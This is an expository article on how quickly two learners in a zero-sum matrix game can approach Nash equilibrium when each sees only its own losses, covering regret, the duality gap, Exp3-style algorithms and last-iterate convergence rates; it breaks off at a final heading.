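# How fast players in a zero-sum game can approach equilibrium when each sees only its own losses

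## The game, what the players see, and how error is measured

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's loss is the other's gain. When the players repeat the game, each can adjust to earlier rounds, and under some learning rules the pair approaches an equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing its strategy alone. How quickly they approach it depends on what they can see. In one version with little information, the players do not know the payoffs at the start, never see each other's actions and cannot communicate. After each round, each player learns only its own loss or gain.

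Theorists now know the best possible speeds in that version, up to logarithmic factors. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games...*, report that the average of all strategies used so far can come within roughly t^(-1/2) of equilibrium after t rounds. The strategies played in round t cannot converge faster than t^(-1/3) in expectation, or t^(-1/4) with high probability. These speeds are of interest partly because of self-play, in which a program trains against itself. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, credit self-play with producing superhuman programs for Go, poker, Stratego and Diplomacy.

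### Matrix games and mixed strategies

A matrix game is a table of payments. The min-player chooses a row a and the max-player chooses a column b at the same time, and the min-player pays the entry G(a, b). In matching pennies, an example from *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019), each player shows one face of a penny, so the table has two rows and two columns. The min-player takes both pennies if the faces match and loses its own if they differ.

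| Min-player's loss | Max-player shows heads | Max-player shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Min-player shows heads | −1 | +1 |
| Min-player shows tails | +1 | −1 |

If the min-player settles on one face, an opponent who knows which one can win the coin, so the min-player does better to randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions. When the min-player uses x and the max-player uses y, the expected loss is xᵀGy, the sum of x(a) G(a, b) y(b) over all pairs of actions (a, b).

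The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, states that once both players may randomise it no longer matters who commits first:

min over x of (max over y of xᵀGy) = max over y of (min over x of xᵀGy)

That common number is the value of the game. In matching pennies it is zero, and each player secures it by showing heads with probability 1/2. If the players could not randomize, the left side would be 1 and the right side −1.

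A pair of strategies that secures the value for both players is a Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium strategy keeps its user's expected loss at or below the value, whatever the opponent does. Orabona points out that this holds even if the opponent knows the strategy in advance. A game can have many equilibria. In Orabona's cake-cutting game, for example, one player cuts the cake and the other picks a piece. The cutter's equilibrium strategy is to cut evenly, and it forms an equilibrium with any chooser's strategy that picks the larger piece at least half the time.

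### The duality gap

Learners rarely land exactly on an equilibrium, so the theory needs a measure of how far off they are. The standard one is the duality gap, which some papers call the exploitability gap:

gap(x, y) = max over y′ of xᵀGy′ − min over x′ of x′ᵀGy

The first term is the min-player's loss if the max-player switched to a best response, and the second is the min-player's loss if it switched to its own best response. Their difference is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly at equilibrium. Each player always has a best response that is a single action, so computing the gap only requires comparing columns and comparing rows.

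Suppose that in matching pennies the min-player shows heads 70% of the time and the max-player 40%. The max-player expects −0.7 + 0.3 = −0.4 from heads and +0.4 from tails. The min-player expects to lose −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2 with heads and −0.2 with tails. The gap is 0.4 − (−0.2) = 0.6. The min-player currently loses 0.08 a round on average. By switching alone to always showing tails, the max-player could gain 0.32 a round, or the min-player 0.28.

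The gap avoids problems with two simpler measures of error. The first, the difference between the expected loss and the value of the game, can be zero even when the players are not at equilibrium. If the min-player plays evenly while the max-player always shows heads, the expected loss equals the game's value, zero, but the gap is 1. The second is the distance between the current probabilities and the equilibrium probabilities. Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, object that this distance has no strategic meaning. If the stakes of matching pennies are cut to a hundredth of a coin, for instance, the 70% and 40% strategies remain the same distance from equilibrium, while the gap drops from 0.6 to 0.006.

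If the gap is at most ε, neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. Conversely, if neither can gain more than ε, the gap is at most 2ε. Some papers assume losses between 0 and 1 and others between −1 and 1, which changes the constants in their bounds but not the exponents.

### What happens in a round

*Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2023) sets out the protocol in the form later papers use. For a matrix game, round t runs as follows.

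1. The min-player settles on a mixed strategy xₜ and the max-player on yₜ.
2. Each draws an action from its own strategy, independently of the other.
3. Both see the same random number, a loss to the min-player and a gain to the max-player. Its mean is the matrix entry for the two actions.

The players are uncoupled, meaning that each runs its own procedure on its own observations. The noise in the third step can be large. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) proves its lower bound using games in which every loss is 0 or 1, and the players' actions only shift the probability of a 1 between about one in three and about two in three. A player who sees a 1 therefore learns very little about its opponent's action. Since the player does not know the matrix either, it could not work out that action even from a noiseless loss.

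Three kinds of feedback recur in the literature. Suppose again that the max-player shows heads 40% of the time. Under gradient feedback, the min-player sees the expected loss of each action against that mixed strategy, 0.2 for heads and −0.2 for tails, without noise and without having to try both. The strategies in play can approach equilibrium at rate 1/t in this setting, which Hait and colleagues call idealised. Under bandit feedback, the min-player sees only the realised loss of the face it showed, either −1 or +1.

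The remaining kind is bandit feedback where the min-player also sees the opponent's action. The min-player still gets one noisy loss per round but knows which matrix entry produced it, and so can estimate the matrix entry by entry. Sellers who can see a competitor's price have this kind of feedback. With this feedback, Hait and colleagues recover the t^(-1/2) rate for the strategies in play. The term "bandit feedback" on its own means that the opponent's action is hidden.

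### Regret

Most learning rules for games began as rules for a single player facing an arbitrary sequence of losses. They are judged by regret, which is the player's total loss over T rounds minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight. If the max-player showed heads in 60 rounds out of 100 and tails in 40, the min-player's best single action would have been heads, with a total loss of −20. A min-player who tossed a fair coin each round would have an expected loss of 0, and so an expected regret of 20.

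The comparison is with a fixed action because, as *Lectures on optimization* (2026) explains, no player can match a changing benchmark when an adversary picks the losses. Against a fixed benchmark, a player can achieve regret of order √T, and no algorithm can improve on that order in the worst case. A player is "no-regret" if its regret per round tends to zero. The concept of regret seems to go back to the statistician Leonard Savage, who according to Orabona proposed it in 1951 for single decisions. In 1957 James Hannan extended it to a sequence of games and designed a randomised rule for repeated zero-sum games whose expected average regret vanishes. If both players have regret of order √T, their average strategies have a duality gap of order √T/T = T^(-1/2), which gives the exponent 1/2.

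### Estimating the losses of actions not played

A no-regret rule normally uses the loss of every action, but bandit feedback reveals only the loss of the action played. The usual solution is an importance-weighted estimate, which divides the observed loss by the probability x(a) of playing the chosen action a and assigns zero to every other action. The estimate is right on average because an action's loss is scaled up by 1/x(a) but observed in only a fraction x(a) of rounds. When losses lie between 0 and 1, the max-player applies the same estimate to one minus the loss.

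The estimates are unbiased, but they have high variance for rarely used actions. Suppose a player uses an action 1% of the time and its loss is always 0.5. The estimate is 0 in 99 rounds out of 100 and 50 in the remaining one, so its mean is 0.5, the correct value. The mean square is 0.01 × 2,500 = 25, so the variance is 24.75 and the standard deviation is almost 5, ten times the true loss. For an action with the same loss played half the time, the estimate is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the variance is 0.25. To bring the standard error down to 0.05, the player must average about 100 rounds of estimates for the common action and 9,900 for the rare one.

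In general the mean square is the average squared loss divided by x(a), which grows without limit as x(a) goes to zero. This is a problem in any game whose equilibrium gives some action probability zero, because a player's information about that action gets worse as the player approaches equilibrium.

### Exponential weights and mirror descent

The player must then turn its estimates into a new strategy. Gradient descent, the standard method of numerical optimisation, looks for a point with low estimated loss that is not far from the present one. With g for the vector of losses and η for the learning rate, the next strategy is the x that minimises

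⟨g, x⟩ + (1/2η) ‖x − xₜ‖²

Mirror descent keeps this form but measures "far" differently, replacing half the squared distance with a Bregman divergence. To construct one, take a strictly convex function ψ and draw its tangent at a point y. The divergence of x from y is the height of ψ above that tangent at x:

B(x; y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ⟨∇ψ(y), x − y⟩

It is zero only when x and y coincide. Taking half the squared length for ψ gives back gradient descent. Taking the negative entropy, the sum of x(a) ln x(a), gives for probability distributions the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

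KL(x, y) = sum over a of x(a) ln( x(a) / y(a) )

The order of the arguments matters, so the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. The divergence of an even split from a 99-to-1 split is about 1.61, but in the other direction it is about 0.64. The divergence of x from y is large when an action is likely under x but very unlikely under y.

With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the minimisation has an explicit solution, known as exponential weights. The player multiplies each probability by exp(−η g(a)) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) describes the update equivalently as a gradient step in transformed coordinates, here the logarithms of the probabilities, followed by a projection back onto the probability distributions.

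Exp3 is the exponential weights algorithm run on importance-weighted loss estimates. Suppose η is 0.1 and a player chooses between two actions with equal probability. If the player draws an action and suffers a loss of 1, the estimated loss is 2, and the action's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.45. If the action's probability had started at 0.01, the estimate would have been 100, and that single draw would have cut the probability to less than one in two million.

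These jumps do little harm to expected regret. Orabona proves that with d actions and losses between 0 and 1, Exp3 has expected regret of at most √(2dT ln d), only √d times the bound for a player who sees every loss. The proof weights each action's squared estimate by that action's probability, which cancels the 1/x(a). But it also assumes that the opponent fixed all the losses before play began, which an opponent who is also learning does not do. Fiegel and colleagues (2025) warn that in a game, the unbounded variance of the plain estimates theoretically prevents even the average strategies from converging. A common fix, implicit exploration, adds a small number to the estimate's denominator. If that number is 0.01 in the 1% example above, the occasional estimate drops from 50 to 25, which halves the spread but also halves the mean, so the player underestimates the loss.

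### From exponents to rounds

If the gap shrinks at a rate of t^(-α), it reaches ε after about (1/ε)^(1/α) rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. When ε is small, a small difference in α therefore makes a large difference in the number of rounds.

| Exponent | Rounds for a gap of 0.1 | Extra factor to halve the gap | Where it arises under bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 100 | 4 | Average strategies |
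| 1/3 | 1,000 | 8 | Strategies in play, best rate in expectation |
| 1/4 | 10,000 | 16 | Strategies in play, best rate with high probability |
| 1/5 | 100,000 | 32 | Strategies in play, Cai and colleagues, 2025 |
| 1/8 | 100,000,000 | 256 | Strategies in play, Cai and colleagues, 2023 |

On the same reckoning the 1/t rate under gradient feedback needs ten rounds.

The constants can matter as much as the exponent, especially when they depend on the number of actions. Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, found that the 2026 proof by Fiegel and colleagues bounds the gap by about d² t^(-1/4) when each player has d actions, so reaching a gap of ε takes at most about d⁸/ε⁴ rounds. The older bound, with exponent 1/5, gives d/ε⁵. For ten actions and a gap of 0.1, the newer bound is a trillion rounds and the older one is a million. With ten actions,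 the newer bound is smaller only for gaps below one ten-millionth. Both are upper bounds, and actual play may converge much sooner.

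## What counts as learning independently

The term "uncoupled" has changed meaning since economists introduced it, and papers on zero-sum games still define it in different ways. These differences affect which algorithms qualify and what the known limits on speed rule out.

### From hidden payoffs to hidden actions

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, called a learning rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoffs. They may depend on the player's own payoffs and on everyone's current strategies, since it is much easier to observe what others do than why they do it. In symbols, player i's mixed strategy xᵢ changes at the speed

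dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ)

where x lists all the players' current strategies and uᵢ is player i's own payoff function.

They proved that no smooth rule of this kind reaches equilibrium in every game, even among games with a single equilibrium. One of their examples has three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to choose a different action from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. When player i succeeds, it earns aᵢ if it used its first action and 1 if it used its second, where aᵢ is close to 1. In equilibrium, player 1 uses its first action with probability a₃/(a₃ + 1), which makes player 3 indifferent between its two actions. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) points out that player 1's equilibrium strategy therefore depends on a payoff that player 1 does not know.

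Suppose players 2 and 3 are mixing evenly, with a₁ and a₂ equal to 1. If a₃ is 1.1, player 1 is at equilibrium with a probability of about 0.524 and must stay there. If a₃ is 1, player 1 should move to 0.5. But its own payoffs and everyone's strategies are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must keep it at 0.524 in both. The same argument applies to the other two players. Since none of them corrects its own errors, the equilibrium cannot be stable. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell later avoided this problem by giving players random experimentation and some memory.

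The impossibility result does not apply to two-player zero-sum games, because a player who knows its own payoffs knows the whole game and could compute an equilibrium strategy before the first round. The original definition therefore hardly restricts players in these games.

Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Kim (2011) proposed a stricter condition, strong uncoupledness, in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Algorithms for Zero-Sum Games*. The players get gradient feedback, but they start without the payoff matrix and do not know how many actions the opponent has. They can store only a fixed number of past strategies and payoff vectors, or running totals of them, and can do only polynomial-time computation in each round. The memory limit stops them from recording the whole matrix piece by piece and then solving it in private.

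Under bandit feedback, players see much less. *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013) calls a rule completely uncoupled, or payoff-based, if it uses only the player's own past actions and realised payoffs. A player following such a rule doesn't need to know how many other players there are.

### Convergent and rational

Cai and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, wanted algorithms with three properties:

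- **Uncoupled:** each player runs a standalone procedure that receives only its own realised loss or gain (and the current state, if the game has states), with no communication or shared randomness.
- **Convergent:** if both players use the procedure, their strategies in play approach a Nash equilibrium.
- **Rational:** if the opponent's strategy settles down to a fixed one, the player's strategy approaches a best response to it.

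The last two go back to *Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Bowling and Veloso, 2001), which found that existing algorithms failed to combine them. An algorithm can converge without being rational. Minimax-Q, from 1994, learns an equilibrium strategy and keeps playing it even against a weak opponent. If the max-player in matching pennies shows heads 70% of the time, a min-player at equilibrium breaks even on average, although it could win an average of 0.4 a round by always showing heads.

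An uncoupled and convergent procedure avoids this fault automatically. *Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent...* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives the argument, which applies to the example as follows.

1. Replace the max-player with an opponent who has only one action. In the new game, heads costs the min-player −1 with probability 0.7 and +1 with probability 0.3, and tails the reverse.
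2. The min-player's losses have the same distribution as before. Since it never sees the opponent's action, it behaves exactly as it did in the original game.
3. An opponent with one action has only one strategy, so it can count as using the procedure too. The convergence guarantee therefore applies to the new game.
4. The equilibrium of the new game is for the min-player always to show heads, which is its best response in the original game.

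The rate also carries over. Hait and colleagues note that when the opponent has only one action, the duality gap is the player's expected loss minus the expected loss of its best action. The second step of the argument would fail if the player saw its opponent's actions, because it could then tell the two games apart.

The proof by Wei and colleagues covers only an opponent whose strategy is fixed from the start, while the definition also includes one whose strategy is still settling down. They say their algorithm handles that case too, but do not prove it. The one-action game does not directly cover this case, because its losses would have to change over time.

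### The disagreement over shared seeds

Cai and colleagues explicitly excluded shared randomness in their 2023 definition. In 2025, Cai and colleagues said more loosely that uncoupled players avoid extensive coordination, such as shared randomness.

Fiegel and colleagues, also in 2025, call an algorithm uncoupled if it controls the two players independently, without active communication, and neither player can observe the other's actions. They acknowledge that this definition is informal. In one of their algorithms, a shared seed, which is a random number both players know before play begins, determines when the players explore. Fiegel and colleagues acknowledge that such players are not "truly uncoupled in the usual sense", and their 2026 paper describes the method as a coupling of the players.

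| Definition | Payoffs known at the start | Seen in each round | Further limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003 | Its own | Everyone's strategies | None |
| Daskalakis and colleagues, 2011 | None | Expected payoff of each of its actions | Little memory, polynomial-time computation |
| Cai and colleagues, 2023 | None | Its own realised loss | No communication or shared randomness |
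| Fiegel and colleagues, 2025 | None | Its own realised loss | No active communication |

For their lower bound, Fiegel and colleagues assume only that the max-player's sampled actions are never observed. They let the strategies depend on extra randomness (a seed), which the players may share. Allowing a seed makes the lower bound stronger because it then covers more algorithms, but an algorithm that needs a seed has a weaker guarantee. The seeded algorithm reaches exponent 1/3 in expectation. The 2026 algorithm by Fiegel and colleagues needs no seed and reaches exponent 1/4 with high probability.

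A shared seed is drawn before play, so it carries no information about the matrix and can only help the players coordinate. It must not determine their actions. If the max-player used the seed to choose between heads and tails, a min-player who knew the rule could predict every choice. The argument for rationality still seems to hold with a seed, because an opponent with only one action plays it whatever the seed is.

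### A common clock

Players who start together can count rounds, and the definitions do not forbid this. Daskalakis and colleagues explicitly let each player store the round number. In their algorithm, the players help each other with computations by playing particular strategies at particular times, which the paper describes as careful choreography. The algorithm by Wei and colleagues also relies on timing under bandit feedback, because both players hold their strategies steady for a block of rounds while they estimate losses. Cai and colleagues list this algorithm as uncoupled, but with an asterisk, because it needs coordinated updates and some prior knowledge of the game.

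A timetable fixed in advance, like a seed, contains no information about the matrix, so these definitions seem to allow it. But it cannot always replace a seed. Suppose both players agree to explore in every hundredth round, using strategies far from equilibrium. The strategies they play then never converge, because the gap is large in rounds 100, 200, 300 and so on. The same is true if they explore less often but never stop. If a shared seed picks the rounds instead, each round has only a small chance of being used for exploration, so its expected gap can be small.

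### Signalling through play

Each player's losses depend on what the other does, so players could communicate even without a channel for messages. Fiegel and colleagues acknowledge that a player could pass on information through artificial choices of strategy, and that it is hard to write a mathematical definition that excludes this. Daskalakis and colleagues face a similar problem under gradient feedback, where a player could hide a long message in the last decimal places of its probabilities. They say their algorithms do not cheat in this way, but they do not try to define cheating.

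Signaling through play is slow under bandit feedback. In the games used for the lower bound, switching columns changes the chance of a loss of 1 from about one in three to about two in three. By a rough calculation, a min-player that keeps to one row needs about 45 rounds to tell with 99% confidence which column the max-player is using. But a max-player that sticks to one column is far from its equilibrium strategy, which is an even split between the columns. If it stays closer to equilibrium by playing one column either 55% or 45% of the time, the min-player needs about 4,900 rounds to tell which with the same confidence. In general, detecting a deviation of δ from the even split takes on the order of 1/δ² rounds.

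Slow signals could still matter because of how Fiegel and colleagues state their assumption. Taken literally, it prevents even the max-player from using its own past actions, which ordinary bandit algorithms do use. They consider this restriction reasonable because the max-player's equilibrium strategy is the same in all of these games, so the max-player has nothing to learn for itself. But it could learn something useful to the min-player, whose equilibrium strategy depends on a small unknown number in the matrix. A max-player who remembers its actions can compare its average gains from the two columns. If the average is higher for the first, the min-player is using its first row too often.

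After t rounds this comparison is accurate to about t^(-1/2). The max-player could then report the result by slightly favouring one column or the other, following a prearranged code. The message needs only about log t bits, so a bias of about t^(-1/2), up to logarithmic factors, would be enough to send it in another t rounds. By this estimate, the pair could stay within roughly t^(-1/2) of equilibrium in these particular games, closer than the lower bound permits. This is only a sketch for a family of games whose form both players know, not an algorithm for every matrix. But it suggests that the lower bound depends on assuming that players don't send such signals.

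### The loss as a public coin

Both players see the same realised number, so they can use it as a shared coin toss. If they each choose heads or tails with probability 1/2 in matching pennies, the number is equally likely to be −1 or +1. After 20 rounds they share a random sequence with about a million possible values.

Players could apparently make a seed even under a definition that forbids one. If the coin is biased, they can group rounds in pairs, keep only the pairs with two different results, and use the order of those results as a fair toss. This works as long as they hold their strategies fixed. They would need more tosses as play went on, because exploration rounds become rarer and selecting them takes more random digits.

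Daskalakis and colleagues similarly use payoffs to assign roles. If the players do not know which of them is the row player, they can play at random until one receives a positive payoff, and that player takes the role. Adding independent noise to each player's loss would make this kind of coordination less reliable, since the players would no longer always see the same number.

### Working out the opponent's action

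A player who does not know the matrix cannot identify the opponent's action from a single noiseless loss, but may be able to after many rounds. Suppose one row of the matrix contains the losses 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. Each time the min-player plays that row and sees 0.4, it knows that the opponent has played the same action. It does not yet know what loss that action would produce in another row.

If the players share a clock, they can play their actions in an agreed order, so each knows the opponent's action without seeing it. With ten actions each, they can go through all 100 combinations this way, after which both know the whole matrix. From round 101 they can play an equilibrium and keep the gap at exactly zero. If the entries in each row are distinct, the min-player can also infer the opponent's action from every later loss.

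Noise prevents this when it is large enough to hide the differences between entries. If every loss is 0 or 1, a player learns little about a matrix entry's mean from a single visit, and estimating the mean to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² visits. The players could then never finish exploring. Noise that moved each loss by at most 0.01 would not be enough, because a player could still tell 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 apart.

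## The average strategy and the strategy in play

If two players each keep their regret low, their average strategies approach equilibrium, even if neither knows it is playing a game. The proof takes a few lines and explains the exponent 1/2. It does not cover the strategies played in individual rounds, which may stay far from equilibrium forever.

### From regret to the duality gap

Suppose the players use strategies x₁, …, x_T and y₁, …, y_T, with averages x̄ and ȳ. If the min-player had used a fixed strategy x′ throughout, its total expected loss would have been T x′ᵀGȳ. Its regret is therefore

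R_min = (sum over t of xₜᵀGyₜ) − T · (min over x′ of x′ᵀGȳ)

and by the same reasoning the max-player's regret is

R_max = T · (max over y′ of x̄ᵀGy′) − (sum over t of xₜᵀGyₜ)

One player's loss is the other's gain, so the two sums cancel when we add the regrets. Dividing by T leaves

gap(x̄, ȳ) = (R_min + R_max) / T

Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published the result behind this identity in 1999, and Cai and colleagues extended it in 2025 to zero-sum games among many players on a network. The identity holds however the players choose their strategies. If the players' actions fully determine the losses, it also holds for the actions they draw, with the frequencies of those actions replacing the average strategies.

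Matching pennies shows that the identity does not limit the gap of the strategies in play. Suppose the players show heads and heads, then heads and tails, then tails and tails, then tails and heads, and repeat. After each round, the loser switches to the face that would have won. After every four rounds, both regrets are zero and both averages are an even split, so the gap of the averages is zero. But the gap of the strategies in play is 2 in every round, the largest possible in this game.

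### The rate for average strategies

Under bandit feedback, each player needs a rule that keeps regret near √T even when the opponent is also learning. One such rule is EXP3-IX, which Neu analysed in *Explore no more* (2015). It runs exponential weights with implicit exploration, which means adding a small number γ to the denominator of each loss estimate.

Earlier algorithms with high-probability guarantees made the player choose actions uniformly at random in about √(dT) rounds, where d is the number of actions. These rounds can add a lot of loss when many actions are bad. EXP3-IX instead biases the loss estimates, without requiring such rounds. *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) describes this as "merely pretending to explore".

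The bias keeps bad luck from making a good action look much worse than it is. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total estimated loss of every action exceeds its true total by at most ln(d/δ)/(2γ). But the underestimates can also add about γdT to the regret, and the usual analysis of exponential weights adds ln d/η + ηdT/2 to the bound. If γ is η/2 and η is about √(ln d/(dT)), all of these terms are of order √(dT ln d), ignoring the dependence on δ.

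The player does not need to know T. It can use ηₜ = √(ln d/(dt)) in round t, again with γₜ = ηₜ/2. For losses between 0 and 1, Neu proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the regret is then at most

4√(dT ln d) + (2√(dT/ln d) + 1) ln(2/δ)

With ten actions, a million rounds and δ = 0.05, the bound on each player's regret is about 34,600. If the losses themselves are not noisy, the frequencies of the players' actions have a gap of at most 0.07 with probability at least 90%. The average mixed strategies differ from these frequencies only by sampling error, which is also of order T^(-1/2).

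No algorithm can improve on the exponent. If the max-player has only one action, the game becomes a one-player bandit problem, in which the min-player looks for the action with the lowest mean loss. Suppose one action is better than the others by ε. To find it, the player needs about 1/ε² noisy observations of each of the d actions, or d/ε² rounds in all. After T rounds it therefore cannot reliably detect an advantage smaller than about √(d/T), and its average strategy may have a gap of that size. Hait and colleagues also give t^(-1/2) as the best possible rate for average strategies under bandit feedback, because of standard statistical limits. The bound for EXP3-IX is larger than √(d/T) only by a factor of order √(ln d).

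### Cycling in matching pennies

Exponential weights has low regret, but in matching pennies it moves the players away from equilibrium. This happens even under gradient feedback, where they have no noise to deal with. Let x and y be the probabilities with which the min-player and the max-player show heads. In each round,

ln(x/(1 − x)) rises by 2η(2y − 1)

ln(y/(1 − y)) falls by 2η(2x − 1)

The min-player wants to match, so it moves towards heads when the max-player favours heads. The max-player wants to differ, so it moves away from heads when the min-player favours heads. Their strategies therefore circle the equilibrium, where each plays heads with probability 1/2.

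The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) shows whether the players are getting closer to equilibrium. It has its maximum, 1/16, there. If the players took infinitely small steps, the product would stay constant and they would follow the same loop forever. With finite steps, each step follows a tangent to the loop and lands outside it, so the product falls every round. Near equilibrium with η = 0.1, one circuit takes about 63 rounds, and the players finish it about 37% farther from equilibrium than they started. A smaller η slows this outward drift but does not reverse it.

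James Bailey and Georgios Piliouras proved in 2018 that exponential weights drifts towards the boundary in this way in zero-sum games whose equilibria give every action positive probability. The players' average strategies can still be close to equilibrium, because the regret bound does not depend on where the strategies in individual rounds go.

### A conflict between low regret and convergence

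One might hope to avoid the drift with a better no-regret rule. Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with Optimal No-Regret Learning*, proved that a broad class of rules cannot do so. Their theorem concerns games with two actions per player in which every equilibrium is fully mixed, such as matching pennies. Each player sees the opponent's actions but not its mixed strategy, and uses a rule with three properties:

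- Its regret is at most of order √t against every sequence of opponent actions.
- It is mean-based, so its mixed strategy in round t depends only on t and the fraction of earlier rounds in which the opponent used each action.
- It is monotonic. In any given round, a higher frequency of one opponent action always moves the strategy in the same direction, or leaves it alone. The direction may differ between rounds.

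If both players use such rules, possibly different ones, their mixed strategies cannot converge to equilibrium with probability 1.

The proof first shows that a low-regret rule must be sensitive to small changes in the opponent's play. Suppose the max-player tosses a fair coin for most of t rounds and then shows heads for the last α√t. During the coin tosses, the min-player's expected loss is the same whatever it plays. In the final stretch, however, it would win every round by always showing heads, and staying near an even split would lose about α√t more than that. For large enough α this exceeds the permitted regret, so the min-player must move away from the even split by a fixed amount, even though the final stretch changes the opponent's frequency of heads by only about 1/√t.

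Chance produces changes of the same size. Suppose the min-player uses exponential weights with η = 1/√t and has seen 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails after 10,000 fair tosses. It would then show heads with probability 0.88, although the opponent has played its equilibrium strategy throughout. An imbalance at least this large, in either direction, occurs about a third of the time. The effect does not shrink with more tosses, since an imbalance of one standard deviation after a million tosses still moves the probability to 0.88.

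When both players are learning, Muthukumar and colleagues argue by contradiction that their strategies cannot both converge. If the max-player's strategy converged to its equilibrium mix, its actions would stay random enough for a central limit theorem to apply. Low regret also keeps the average of its mixed strategies within order 1/√t of equilibrium. The frequency of its actions would therefore keep fluctuating by about 1/√t, which would prevent the min-player's strategy from converging.

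They extend the theorem to rules that give extra weight to a fixed number of recent rounds, and to common methods of adapting the learning rate. They conjecture that monotonicity is unnecessary, but have proved this only for an opponent who already plays its equilibrium strategy. The mean-based condition matters more than monotonicity. The algorithm by Hait and colleagues, which also uses the opponent's actions, converges at rate t^(-1/2). It estimates the whole matrix and solves the estimated game, so its strategy depends on more than the opponent's average behaviour.

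The theorem does not directly cover EXP3-IX, whose estimates depend on the player's own random draws. But the same difficulty arises under bandit feedback, where the player's information is even noisier.

### Different senses of convergence

Papers on learning in games often call the pair of strategies in a round an "iterate", and measure convergence in several ways. In the four-round cycle in matching pennies, the average of the iterates converges to equilibrium, but play does not converge by the other measures.

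| Type of convergence | What must approach zero | Value in the four-round cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Average-iterate | Gap of the average strategies | 0 after each full cycle |
| Best-iterate | Smallest gap in any round so far | 2 |
| Random-iterate | Mean of the gaps in all rounds so far | 2 |
| Last-iterate | Gap in the current round | 2 |
| Output | Gap of a pair the players recommend but need not play | 0 after each full cycle, if they recommend the average |

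Last-iterate convergence implies random-iterate convergence, which implies both best-iterate and average-iterate convergence. The implication for the average holds because the gap is convex, so the gap of an average is at most the average of the gaps.

None of these implications holds in reverse. Players who leave equilibrium only in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on converge in the random-iterate sense but not in the last-iterate sense. Some well-known bandit algorithms behave similarly because they occasionally try an action that looks bad. Players who reach equilibrium once and then leave it permanently have only best-iterate convergence. Best-iterate convergence is of little use under bandit feedback, because players cannot measure the gap and so do not know in which round they reached equilibrium.

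Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence...*, found that these notions can differ sharply for a single standard algorithm. They studied optimistic multiplicative weights, a version of exponential weights that counts the most recent loss twice. Under gradient feedback, its strategies converge in many games where those of the ordinary version cycle. But the number of rounds this takes depends heavily on the game. One difficult family has the loss matrix

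| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1/2 + δ | 1/2 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 |

When δ is small, the gap stays above a fixed constant for a stretch of about 1/δ rounds, which begins after at most about (1/δ) ln(1/δ) rounds. One can always delay this stretch by choosing a smaller δ, so no last-iterate rate holds with the same constant for all games of this size. The random-iterate rate is no better than 1/ln T. Yet in games with two actions per player and a fully mixed equilibrium, the best-iterate rate is T^(-1/6).

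### Why one good final round is not enough

A last-iterate bound may hold at every round or only at a round T chosen in advance. The second kind is weaker, and Cai and colleagues point out in their paper on converting averages into last iterates that it is easy to obtain. The players run any no-regret algorithm for T − 1 rounds, and in round T each plays the average of its own past strategies.

With EXP3-IX, this gives a gap of order T^(-1/2) in the final round under bandit feedback, up to logarithmic factors, and the players do not have to communicate. The limits of 1/3 and 1/4 for strategies in play do not rule out this rate, because they apply to algorithms with an anytime guarantee, which must keep the gap small at every round. Here, the players could be as far from equilibrium as the game allows in the first T − 1 rounds.

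Restarting the algorithm with a horizon twice as long each time does not solve the problem, because the gap can be large in the middle of every run. Cai and colleagues found this flaw in a 2023 proof that used doubling to claim a rate of about 1/T but established that rate only for some of the rounds.

An algorithm that needs T in advance may behave well throughout the game, but a bound on its final round does not guarantee this. An anytime bound limits the gap in every round, and therefore the total gap over the game. For example, if the gap in round t is at most t^(-1/4), the gaps over T rounds add up to at most about 1.33 T^(3/4).

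### When players see exact gradients

With exact gradient feedback, the strategies in play can converge as fast as the averages. The extragradient method, which takes a tentative step before the real one, has a last-iterate rate of T^(-1/2). Optimistic gradient descent, which uses the previous gradient to predict the next one, has the same rate. Neither method can do better in the worst case. Anchored versions, which pull the players back towards their starting point with diminishing force, reach 1/T, the best possible rate for methods that use only gradients.

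Cai and colleagues also reach a rate of 1/T, by having players use the running average of another algorithm's strategies, and they reduce the dependence on the number of actions to a logarithm. For two players with ten actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, they bound the gap by 9.2/T at every round T, which guarantees a gap below 0.1 after 93 rounds.

Other results concern linear convergence, in which the gap shrinks by a constant factor per round. This is eventually much faster than 1/T, but for the optimistic methods the factor depends on the game and can be arbitrarily close to 1. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (2026) extends this work to a version of regret matching that needs only one evaluation of the payoffs per round. Regret matching favours actions the player regrets not having used.

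### When the gradients are noisy

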